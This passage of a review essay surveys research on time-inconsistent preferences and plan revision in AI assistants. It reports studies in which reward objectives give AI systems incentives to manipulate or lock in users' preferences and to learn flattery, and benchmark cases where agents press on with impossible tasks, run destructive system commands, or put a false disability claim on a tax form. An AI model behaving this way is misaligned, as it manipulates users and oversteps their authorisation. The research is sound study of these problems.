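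| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change her |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each with a veto | Often permits only doing nothing |

The initial-reward objective is the closest to a precommitted plan. A system with this objective leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he loses his belief by chance, it shows him conspiracy theories until he believes again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob regularly what he wants may not help, because once he is locked in, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

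The same objective can also change a person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he comes to dislike it. He now rates every further step as a poet at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original ambition.

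With some simplification, several objectives resemble existing training methods. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time approximately follow the real-time objective. Training language models on human feedback is usually closer to the final-reward objective, because people compare the model's answers after reading them. By then an answer may already have flattered or misled the reader, so the model can learn to flatter and mislead. In Bob's case, the final-reward objective favours conversion even over a single step, because he would rate it at 100 afterwards.

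ParetoUD requires the policy to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the user could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. This prevents harm by any of those sets of preferences, but it can be too cautious. In the tax job, a user left to herself would postpone the work at date 2. Postponing is worse by her date 1 preferences, but an assistant following ParetoUD isn't allowed to stop her, because stopping her would be worse than doing nothing by her date 2 preferences.

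In Carroll and colleagues' five examples, the constrained objective always leads to inaction, and ParetoUD does so in four. They conclude that each of the eight objectives risks either undesirable influence or excessive caution. Toy examples are enough to show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

### Gaining by changing the user

An agent that scores each step by the user's preferences at that step can raise its score by changing those preferences, even in a way the user would never want. Carroll and colleagues describe a person with two cognitive states. In the first, he rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the second, he rates them at 25 and 20. He prefers to be left alone by a margin of 5 in both states. Influencing him puts him in the second state, and leaving him alone returns him to the first. If he starts in the first state,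 leaving him alone for three steps scores 15. Influencing him twice and then leaving him alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the agent chooses to influence him.

This calculation assumes that a 25 in one cognitive state represents more satisfaction than a 5 in the other. Carroll and colleagues see no reliable way to establish this. They consider whether Bob could protect himself by rating conversion far below −100 in his natural state, but as a conspiracy theorist he could raise his own ratings in response, and the escalation would never end.

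An agent can avoid this comparison by judging the whole future by the person's current preferences, then judging it again tomorrow by the preferences they have then. Such a naive re-planner leaves Bob alone while he is in his natural state, and shows him conspiracy theories if he is already a conspiracy theorist. It still pushes Derek into poetry, but stops once he dislikes poetry. It has no reason to alter a person's preferences just so that it can follow different ones later, because its plans don't account for the fact that it will follow different ones.

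A consistent planner takes this into account, which can give it a reason to interfere. Suppose a friend is about to send Bob a video that would make him a conspiracy theorist from step 2. The assistant can delete the message, which lowers Bob's reward at step 1 from 10 to −20. If it lets the message through, it will show him conspiracy theories at steps 2 and 3, because he will want them by then. Under Bob's natural preferences, letting the message through gives a total reward of 10 − 100 − 100 = −190, while deleting it gives −20 + 10 + 10 = 0, so the consistent planner deletes it.

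The naive planner lets the message through, expecting to do nothing at steps 2 and 3 and earn 30, but then gives Bob what he asks for. The precommitted planner also lets it through, but does nothing afterwards, whatever he asks. A designer who chooses consistent planning so that the assistant respects Bob's later preferences might end up with an assistant that stops him from forming them. The designer would need a separate rule against such interference.

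Shortening the planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. Converting Bob increases the system's reward only over three steps or more, so a system that planned two steps ahead would not convert him. But clickbait brings reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They warn that a recommender with a longer horizon might also learn to make its users addicted.

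### Combining aims with different discount rates

Alice may give health and taste the same importance all week but discount them at different rates, so her request on Friday doesn't have to mean that she has come to care less about her health. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that different discount rates alone can make a plan time-inconsistent.

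In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Each aim discounts exponentially and would be time-consistent by itself. The agent adds up their values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
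| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Judged today, working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the next day, playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so a naive re-planner plays again. It does this every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

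Consistent planning doesn't help here. Playing today doesn't change the options available later, so it adds 0.5 where working would add 0.3, whatever the agent does afterwards. If there is a last day, playing every day is the only consistent plan. The consistent planner could do better only if it had a way to restrict its later choices, like the ready meal in Alice's case.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Let P and W be the values that play and work will have from tomorrow on. Today the agent ranks tomorrow's plans by 0.5P + 0.9W, but tomorrow it will rank them by P + W. The two rankings can agree on every choice only if both aims have the same discount factor. The agent can't avoid the conflict by combining its aims in another way if it follows the usual axioms for choice under risk and is indifferent between two plans whenever they serve each aim equally well. Under those conditions,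 a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the aims' values, with fixed weights.

The agent can keep to its plan by letting the weights depend on the past. After each day, it multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Tomorrow it compares 0.25 for play with 0.27 for work, and works as planned. It needs to remember only one extra number for each aim. In effect, the agent carries today's standard forward, as the tax assistant could by storing the standard of date 0.

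Pitis objects to stopping there, because the preferences held at the first date would then determine everything that follows. He compares this to a generation that must carry out the preferences of its ancestors. Giving every later date some weight in a single overall ranking hardly helps, because if there are infinitely many dates and their values are bounded, the weights must shrink so fast that some finite group of early dates effectively determines the ranking. Optimising the long-run average over unchanging policies is not enough either. It would recommend working every day, although playing once at the start is better by the first date's preferences and no worse by those of any later date.

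He proposes two compromises. The agent can reset the weights every N days, but then it plays at each reset. Alternatively, it can let the weights drift back each day towards those of the current date, a method he calls historical discounting. A parameter η sets how much of the accumulated weights the agent keeps. The agent always follows the person's judgement from the first date if η is 1, and follows their current judgement on each date if η is 0.

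To test this, Pitis lets the agent's preferences change over the first ten days, so that it comes to value play only as an occasional break, one day in ten. These are some of his results:

| η | What the agent does | Value judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
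| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the agent's plan, judged from the first day, is worth only about 3 per cent less than the best plan, and the agent eventually follows the new preferences. With η at 0.98, the plan is worth almost as much as the best one, but the agent doesn't take its first break until about six weeks after its preferences have finished changing. Someone still has to choose η, which sets the compromise between dates and so determines how long the agent takes to act on the later preferences.

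### Inferring what an inconsistent person wants

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the person's preferences at each date. An agent usually has to infer them from what she does, but someone who gives in to temptation may regret it. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

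The method starts with a large set of possible people, who differ in how much they value the available options, what they believe about the world, how impatient they are, how prone they are to random mistakes, and whether they are naive or sophisticated about any impatience. It calculates how likely each possible person would be to act as observed, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable ones. The vegetarian café and the doughnut shop each have an immediate value and a delayed one, so the doughnut shop can be tempting at close range even if the café is better in total.

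The program observes one walk in which somebody heads for the café but ends up in the doughnut shop, and infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. In another test, the program observes three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café, and gives a 59 per cent probability that the person prefers the café. A program that ignores time inconsistency concludes that she prefers doughnuts and has to explain the visit to the café as a random mistake.

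A probability of 59 per cent is weak evidence, though it rises if the program starts with the assumption that people rarely act at random. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the walks, and they rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the most plausible explanation. But they had seen the walker choose the café on earlier occasions. Their answers show that the program's inferences resemble people's, which gives some support for using it in everyday situations like this one.

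In the tax job, ignoring the inconsistency would lead to bad scheduling. Suppose an assistant's user has b = 0.5, and the assistant sees her put off 6 hours of work at date 2 and do 10 hours at date 3 instead. If it assumes that she discounts exponentially, it infers that each date of delay multiplies the weight of an hour by less than 0.6. It would then expect her to choose date 3 in advance as well, and might book all her work as late as possible. But at date 1 she would choose to do the work at date 2. The assistant could learn this by observing both what she chooses in advance and what she chooses at the time.

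Such a comparison reveals the conflict but doesn't show which choice reflects what she really wants. Evans and colleagues settle this by assuming that her preference is given by the option's total value before discounting. Carroll and colleagues are sceptical that any method can recover a person's true preferences from behaviour alone. They cite proofs that it is impossible in general to learn a person's biases and preferences together without further assumptions, because different combinations can produce the same behaviour.

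### Copying or correcting the user

Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf an artificial agent chooses. It might act as a proxy for the individual user, or for somebody who controls many agents, such as a designer or regulator. In one of her examples, an automated rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But somebody who sets a rule for 100 independent cases will almost certainly save more people by taking the chance each time, with an average of 150 saved instead of 100. The right design therefore depends on whether the agent acts for the user or for the person setting the rule.

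Thoma's argument concerns risk, and it only partly carries over to time inconsistency, because risks largely cancel out over many cases while conflicts between judgements made at different dates don't. If 1,000 users have the same tax job, postponing it takes 4,000 extra hours. But judged at date 2, postponing still weighs less than doing the job then, 5,000 against 6,000. Considering many users together therefore doesn't show which date's judgement should count. A designer who writes the rule before any user has a tax job may naturally count all the hours equally and prefer doing the job at date 2, but that is the designer's judgement rather than the user's.

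An assistant acting as the user's proxy doesn't have to copy everything she does. Thoma holds that such an agent should follow considered human judgement, and a craving at the end of a long day may not qualify. Alice's instruction on Monday looks more considered, but she may have thought just as carefully before changing her mind on Friday. An assistant that always treated the earlier judgement as the considered one would never let her reconsider.

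Correcting her can also be paternalistic. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on somebody is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately hers to make, as Alice's choice of dinner clearly is. Thoma discusses letting users adjust the agent's ethical settings as one solution, which keeps companies and governments from imposing one view where reasonable people disagree. But the agent would still have to decide which of Alice's judgements to follow, because she could choose a strict setting on Monday and switch it off on Friday.

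A notice period like the one for the tax job would help separate temptation from a real change of mind. Suppose 100 users ask their assistants to drop an earlier instruction, 70 because they are tempted and 30 because they have reconsidered. Agreeing at once lets the 70 give in to temptation, while always refusing holds the 30 to a rule they no longer accept. If the assistants wait a day before agreeing, most of the 70 may lose interest, and the 30 still get what they want, a day late. This works less well if the temptation lasts longer than the delay.

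Who chose the rule also affects who is responsible for the result. Thoma considers it unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from a designer's perspective. If Alice set the delay herself, she shares responsibility for having to wait. If the company imposed the delay because it works well for most customers, the company should be responsible for the cases where the delay does harm.

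The assistant can also ask Alice on Monday what should allow it to stop following her instruction, such as a doctor's advice or a second request the next day. Her answer would be a preference about which of her later preferences to follow. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Alice must be able to revise her answer later, and the assistant should have nothing to gain from how she revises it.

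## How should an agent revise a plan under way, and how well do current agents do it?

When a user changes her mind, her assistant has often already done part of the work, such as booking a flight, sending an email or filling in half a form. An outside event, such as the airline cancelling the flight, can also interrupt a plan partway through. The assistant can then repair the plan by changing the affected part and keeping the rest, replan by building a new plan from scratch, or abandon the goal and tell the user why.

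Suppose a user has accepted a plan for a trip with a flight, a hotel, a rental car and a museum visit on the first afternoon. The airline cancels the flight, and the next one lands in the evening. To repair the plan, the assistant books the later flight and moves the museum visit to the next morning. If it replans from scratch, it may find a slightly cheaper trip with a different hotel and different days, but the user has to check everything again and warn the friends she was going to meet. If the trip was for a wedding that afternoon, the assistant should probably abandon it.

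Researchers in automated planning have compared repair and replanning since the 1990s. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan takes no less computation than planning from scratch. In 2006, Maria Fox, Alfonso Gerevini, Derek Long and Ivan Serina argued for reusing plans because observers and cooperating agents rely on predictable ones. They introduced a measure called plan stability, which counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, old or new. If the old plan is A, B, C, D and the new one is A, B, E, the count is 3 (C, D and E).

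Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, recounts the results of Fox and her colleagues. In one set of test problems, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66 per cent. Repair's advantage also grew with the size of the problem. Fox and her colleagues did not work out when repair is the better choice, which Tewari tries to do. His paper is a theoretical preprint, and he fitted none of his numbers to data. He works at an investment firm that specialises in AI.

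### How damage spreads

A step that fails can also undermine every later step that depends on it. Tewari therefore measures damage as the share of the plan's steps that either fail or depend, directly or indirectly, on one that does. If a single step fails at random, the expected number of damaged steps is

1 + R/n

where n is the number of steps in the plan and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other. In a plan of 30 steps that each need the one before, all 435 pairs count, so one failure damages 15.5 steps on average, or about half the plan. If the same 30 steps form three separate chains of ten, there are only 135 such pairs and the average falls to 5.5. If no step depends on any other, it is 1.

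This measure gives the worst case. If the assistant finds another flight that lands at the same time, the hotel and the museum visit don't need to change, even though both depended on the cancelled flight.

### When repair beats a new plan

Tewari compares three payoffs:

- **Repair:** V − loss of quality − cost of repairing − s × steps changed
- **Replan:** V − cost of planning − s × steps changed
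- **Abandon:** W

V is the value of the best plan still available, W is the value of giving up or handing the problem to a person, and s is the harm that each changed step does to people or programs relying on the old plan. Repair takes more effort and gives a worse result as the damage grows, while a new plan takes the same effort whatever the damage. Under these assumptions, the agent should repair the plan if the damage is below a certain threshold and replan if it is above, provided that a new plan is worth more than giving up.

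In his baseline example, the plan has 30 steps and V is 40. Making a new plan costs 3 and changes 24 steps. If d is the damaged share of the plan, repairing costs 6d^1.2, lowers quality by 8d^1.5 and changes 7.5d steps. The total losses, compared with V, are then:

| Damage | Repair, s = 0 | Replan, s = 0 | Repair, s = 0.25 | Replan, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
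| 50% | 5.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 10.3 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 9.0 |

When changing a step carries no penalty, repair and replanning are equally good if about 32 per cent of the plan is damaged. With a penalty of 0.25 per changed step, that threshold rises to about 65 per cent, because replanning changes many more steps than repair does. Above a penalty of about 0.67, repair is better even if the whole plan is damaged.

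Whether an agent should repair its plan also depends on how the steps are linked. When changes carry no penalty and the 30 steps form a single chain, the agent should repair the plan only if the failure hits one of the last nine steps. With three chains of ten, it should repair the plan unless the failure hits the first step of a chain. A designer who wants an agent to keep most of its plan after a failure can therefore have it avoid unnecessary dependencies between steps.

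Giving up can be the best choice when the penalty for changing a plan is high. If W is 30, the agent loses 10 by abandoning the goal. With a penalty of 0.4 per changed step, it would lose 12.6 by making a new plan, so it should never replan. It should repair the plan if the damage is no more than about 66 per cent, and otherwise give up.

Finding out how bad the damage is may take effort, which is worthwhile only if the answer could change the agent's decision. Suppose changes carry no penalty and the damage is equally likely to be 20 or 50 per cent. Without checking, the agent should replan and lose 3. If it checks, it repairs the lighter damage and loses 1.6, or replans after the heavier damage and loses 3. The average loss is then 2.3, so checking saves about 0.7. If the damage is either 50 or 80 per cent, checking saves nothing because the agent will replan anyway.

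### Why keep a plan when planning is cheap?

In this model, keeping most of an old plan can save planning effort and avoid disturbing others. It never improves the plan's quality, because V is defined as the value of the best plan available. As language models reduce the effort of making new plans, that saving disappears, and the only remaining reason to keep an old plan is that other people rely on it. In the baseline example with no penalty for changes, reducing planning effort to zero lowers the threshold from 32 per cent to zero, so the agent replans after every disturbance. With a penalty of 0.25 per changed step, the threshold falls only from 65 to about 48 per cent.

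Tewari concludes that designers should penalize an agent for every change it makes to a plan that others rely on. The joiner in the bookcase example relied on the agreed price in the same way.

However, reliance is the only remaining reason to repair a plan if two assumptions hold. One is that a new plan always works. If one new plan in ten fails and leaves the user with an outcome worth 20 instead of 40, replanning loses 2 on average, even if it uses no resources. Repair that never fails is then better for damage of up to about 24 per cent, even if nobody relies on the old plan. Tewari covers unreliable planners in an appendix but leaves them out of his result about planning that uses few resources.

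The other assumption is that the agent judges plans by the same standard throughout. The naive re-planner in the tax example went wrong by re-planning at all, so making planning easier would not have helped it. An agent whose standard changes has a reason to keep its plan even when re-planning takes no effort and affects no one else.

### When patches add up

A plan may need several repairs. Tewari assumes that each patch makes the plan a little more awkward to carry out from then on, as quick fixes do in software. Suppose a repair takes 1 hour, a new plan takes 4.5 hours, and each patch adds 6 minutes of work a day for the remaining ten days, or 1 hour in total. If the plan already has p patches, repairing it again takes p + 2 hours: 1 hour for the repair and p + 1 hours of added work from the old and new patches. The agent should repair the plan if it has up to two patches and rebuild it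 if it has three or more.

Since any revision takes effort, it can also be right to leave a plan unchanged. An agent may keep a plan that it would not choose if it were starting afresh, because the improvement would not justify the effort of switching. This is not time inconsistency, because the agent's standard has stayed the same. It keeps the plan because it has already put in the effort to adopt it. The effort of thinking again, which was Bratman's reason for sticking to plans, also favors keeping the plan.

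The assumption about patches may not hold for every repair, since a good repair can simplify a plan. Tewari checked his propositions on thousands of randomly generated cases. These checks show that the algebra is right, but not that real agents have costs like these.

### Travel plans under disruption

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of revising a travel plan. In 500 cases, a single flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In 125 of these, the user required a particular hotel that was no longer available, so the right response was to report that the trip was impossible. In another 200 cases, two or three things became unavailable at once, but a workable trip was always still possible.

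For replanning, a language model turned the user's request into a list of requirements, and a conventional solver looked for a trip that met them. Replanning made no attempt to keep any of the old plan. Hierarchical repair used no language model. It treated the plan as a tree of tasks, replaced the smallest task that contained the failure, and moved up to a larger task if that didn't work. For local editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted items in the existing plan. The language models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

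| Method | Success, one disruption | Plan kept | Success, several disruptions | Plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek | 84.6% | 65% | 85.5% | 57% |
| Replanning, Qwen | 91.0% | 65% | 84.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing, Gemini | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |
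| Local editing, Qwen | 67.0% | 92% | 67.0% | 86% |

The figures for how much of the plan was kept include only the cases in which the method found a valid new trip. After a single disruption, the success rates of the best replanner and hierarchical repair differed by one case in 500, but repair made one change on average, while replanning made more than six. In such cases, repair would be better for an assistant that had to respect other people's arrangements.

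Replanning may not have to discard a third of a plan, because the solver had no instruction to prefer trips that resembled the old one. A designer could add that preference, which would be the penalty for changes that Tewari recommends, and this might close much of the gap.

The results for several disruptions only weakly support Tewari's threshold. He takes them as support because the best replanner beat hierarchical repair only there, but the difference was 8 cases out of 200, and hierarchical repair ran out of its 300 seconds in 12 of its 22 failures. A longer time limit might have removed the difference. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the groups with different combinations of disruptions used different trips, so one can't tell how much the number of disruptions mattered.

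The results also count against his assumption that small repairs take little computation. After a single disruption, local editing with Gemini processed about 23,500 tokens (pieces of text) per case, while replanning with the same model processed about 1,400. The editor had to read the plan and the available alternatives to change one item. For an agent like this, repair can take more computation than replanning even when the damage is slight, so the reason to choose repair has to be that it leaves the rest of the plan alone.

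Both the method and the model affected whether an agent recognised an impossible trip. DeepSeek correctly reported the problem in all 125 cases when it edited the old plan, but in only 68 per cent when it extracted requirements for the solver. Qwen did so in 98 per cent of cases with the solver and 48 per cent when it edited the old plan.

### Failures that the agent does not notice

In the travel study, the agent learned exactly what had become unavailable, but an agent at work often has to find this out for itself. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 400 tasks that required calling a series of simulated tools, such as a currency converter or a flight-booking service. They ran each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault: a tool returned either an error message or plausible-looking but wrong data, and did so either once or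 every time. The model only had to call the tool again after a one-off fault, but after a permanent one it had to find another route or, if there was none, stop.

These are the shares of tasks that two of the models handled correctly, with and without a warning in their instructions that tools might fail:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
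| None | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| Error message, once | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error message, permanent | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Wrong data, once | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Wrong data, permanent | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

Without a warning, both models failed on more than 90 per cent of the tasks with wrong data. They usually accepted the data and carried on, without reaching the point of deciding whether to repair the plan. The warning helped a great deal, which suggests that they failed partly because they did not check the data, rather than because they lacked the ability. But an assistant that checked every answer would spend much of its time doing so, and the study measured efficiency only on runs with a fault, which leaves out the time spent checking when nothing is wrong.

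The models also did worse on tasks with only one possible route than on tasks where they could replace one tool with another. If the only route had a permanent fault, the right response was to stop.

Zhu and colleagues argue that larger models alone will not solve the problem. Among the six models whose size is public, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only 5 points in the recovery rate. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there are only six models, and they come from four developers and were trained in different ways.

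An agent that re-evaluates its plan can do so only as well as it detects changes. Even with a stable standard and a policy for every foreseen failure, it could carry out the wrong part of that policy because it misjudged its situation.

### When the user changes the instructions

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a different disruption, in which users change their request while the agent is working. They took 165 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, such as a shop, a forum and a map service, and split each request into an opening message and a later one that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The later message arrived after the agent had taken about 60 per cent of the steps it took when uninterrupted.

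When a later message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55 per cent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 38 per cent. The three openly available models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, completed between 23 and 30 per cent. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. When an agent succeeded both with and without the message, it needed about the same number of actions, which suggests that it built on its earlier work instead of starting again.

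In one of the failures, a user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to a university, and then added that the starting point was Randyland. The agent noted the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported the time difference for the wrong route.

These figures don't show how much the interruption itself hurt. Zou and colleagues compare their agents with agents that never received the later message, and those agents mostly fail because they lack information they need. Measuring the harm of interruption would also require giving an agent the complete request at the start. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 21 per cent after one interruption to 42 per cent after three, mainly because each interruption brought more of the necessary information.

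### Which finished work survives?

When its instructions change, an agent has to decide which earlier results it can still use. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews as well, the agent can keep all three results. If she no longer cares about luxury, it can drop the rating filter and adjust the next step to rank the longer list. If she wants to be near the airport instead, the results of the location filter are out of date, and so are those of the rating filter, because it was applied to the wrong hotels.

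An agent that looks at each result separately can easily miss the last point, since nobody changed the required rating. Chowdhury proves that any fixed rule that looks only at a step's own requirement, and ignores the steps that supplied its input, must either keep some outdated results or throw away some good ones.

In the proposed solution, a language model only classifies the type of change the user has made. An ordinary program then follows the recorded dependencies and marks each result to keep, patch or discard. In 1,080 travel-planning cases, marking every result correctly cut the average cost by 43 per cent compared with starting again, from 119 to 68. GPT-4o achieved 44 per cent of that saving when it judged the results one at a time. It achieved 90 per cent when it only had to classify the change, on a sample of 300 cases with naturally worded requests.

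In a second set of artificial tasks, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all achieved the full saving when they classified the change once. When they judged one result at a time, they achieved 28, 0 and 4 per cent of it. These are old models, and newer ones may be better at tracing dependencies themselves. The method also needs a complete record of which result depended on which requirement. An assistant working in somebody's email and calendar would not have one unless its designer built in a way to keep it.

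Chowdhury also tested GPT-5 on 120 tasks that it had to resume after a change. When the model kept its finished work and the whole earlier conversation, it succeeded on 11 per cent of the tasks, the same as when it started again. When it kept the finished work but the conversation was replaced with a short summary of what was done and what remained, it succeeded on 52 per cent. The old conversation seems to have kept the model following the old plan. A designer might therefore keep the results of earlier work but not all of the reasoning that led to them.

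### Actions that the agent cannot take back

A search result is easy to discard, but an email is not. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- **No effect on the world:** reading a file or looking up a price. There is nothing to undo.
- **Reversible:** creating a file, which the agent can delete again.
- **Compensable:** booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee, or sending an email that it can correct with another.
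- **Irreversible:** a payment that has gone through, or deleting the only copy of a file.

They argue that an agent's ability to adapt depends on which of these actions it has already taken. If a new instruction conflicts with an irreversible action the agent has already taken, no planning method can fully satisfy it. An agent that expects its user to change her mind should therefore leave irreversible steps until late in the plan if waiting does no harm. But some plans need an irreversible step, such as the session with the accountant in the tax job.

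Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for responding to a new instruction. The agent looks for its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the instruction, undoes or compensates for what it did from that point on, then replans from there. They tested the rule with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps, such as organising an event. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

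| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undo back to the conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Undoing only part of the work gave about the same quality as restarting. The agent discarded far fewer actions, but used about 17 per cent more tokens. Discarding fewer actions matters when the discarded actions have consequences, such as cancellation fees or confusing emails.

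The test also favored the rule. Each new instruction contradicted the first compensable action that the agent had taken, and the agent discarded less than one action on average, which suggests that the conflicting action was usually its latest. If the conflict had come earlier, the rule would have discarded everything after it, including actions that the change didn't affect. For example, if an assistant invites guests to an indoor dinner and then books a photographer, and the user decides on a garden barbecue instead, the rule cancels the photographer as well as the invitations. The rule is the best only among those that go back to a single point and redo the rest.

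An agent that followed the dependencies, as Chowdhury proposes, would keep the photographer. But that method assumes the agent can discard an outdated result without affecting the world. An assistant that sends emails and makes bookings would need to know which of its actions a change affects and which of those it can undo.

### Pressing on when it should stop

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when they should question the task or stop. They designed 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer and tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some tasks seemed harmless until one looked at the files involved, some were ambiguous, and some were contradictory or impossible.

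On average, the agents showed an intention to press on inappropriately in 81 per cent of the tasks and did so in 41 per cent. The rates were 86 and 46 per cent for GPT-5, and 63 and 39 per cent for Claude Opus 4. One task asked for a 20,000-gigabyte area of disk space on a computer without room for it. After failing with the normal menus, agents sometimes kept replanning when they should have abandoned the goal, and tried powerful system commands that left the computer unable to start.

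These rates don't measure how often agents behave like this in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. The models also date from mid-2025, so current ones may do better. Instructions to consider the context or to reflect before acting lowered the rates but left a substantial risk. The newer results on faulty tools and impossible trips suggest that agents still have trouble knowing when to stop, at least in some set-ups.

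### New means and new permissions

An agent that changes how it pursues a goal may go beyond what the user has authorised. If the tax office's website is down, an agent can send the return by post and still meet the goal. In an example from Shayegani and colleagues, an agent filling in a tax form assumed that the user was a citizen with a disability, because this reduced the tax. That also served the goal, but the user had not authorised a false statement.

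The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the user has authorised it. The false statement may take a single click, whereas an entirely new itinerary can stay within the user's budget and dates. A penalty on changed steps would therefore discourage the harmless new itinerary and hardly affect the false statement. An agent needs separate limits on what it may do, and these should stay the same when it replans. Yuan and colleagues built such a limit into their test by counting a new trip as a success only if it met all of the user's original requirements.

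The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes a principle on autonomy that an agent should act within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects it may cause, and when it must pause for clarification or approval.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It wants Claude to look for ways to ask a question while it continues other work, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It also prefers Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, because stopping halfway can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. If Claude can't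 find a way to do the task as specified, it may report this, which Anthropic considers much better than getting round a safeguard.

These rules are consistent with part of Lesmana and Pun's argument for keeping plans open to re-evaluation. An agent may reconsider its plan at any time, but it needs permission before acting on some of its conclusions. Planning ahead for its own later choices can help. If the assistant foresees on Monday that it may want to cancel a booking on Thursday, it can ask for permission on Monday instead of having to stop halfway.

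However, when the user's standard changes, the timing of a request for confirmation affects which of her judgements the assistant follows. If the assistant in the tax job asks an impatient user again at date 2, she will postpone the work that she approved at date 1. Asking again may still be worthwhile before an irreversible action, since the pause also protects her from the assistant's mistakes. For a routine step that she approved in advance, it may only reopen the decision when she is tempted to put the step off.

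### Testing for time inconsistency

None of these tests measures time inconsistency directly. In the studies of disruptions, something changes while the agent is working, so departing from the old plan may be the right response. In the study of unsafe and impossible tasks, the agent makes no earlier plan to compare its actions with. An agent could do well on all these tests and still put off every unpleasant job, or do badly even if its standard never changed.

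A direct test for time inconsistency could follow Hu and Zhou's definition. At date 1, the tester would ask the agent what it will do at date 2 if everything goes as expected. The agent would then continue to date 2 without receiving any news, and choose. Since a language model's answers vary from run to run, the tester would have to repeat this many times. If the agent planned to do the tax job at date 2 in 80 runs out of 100 but did it in only 30, random variation would be unlikely to explain the difference.

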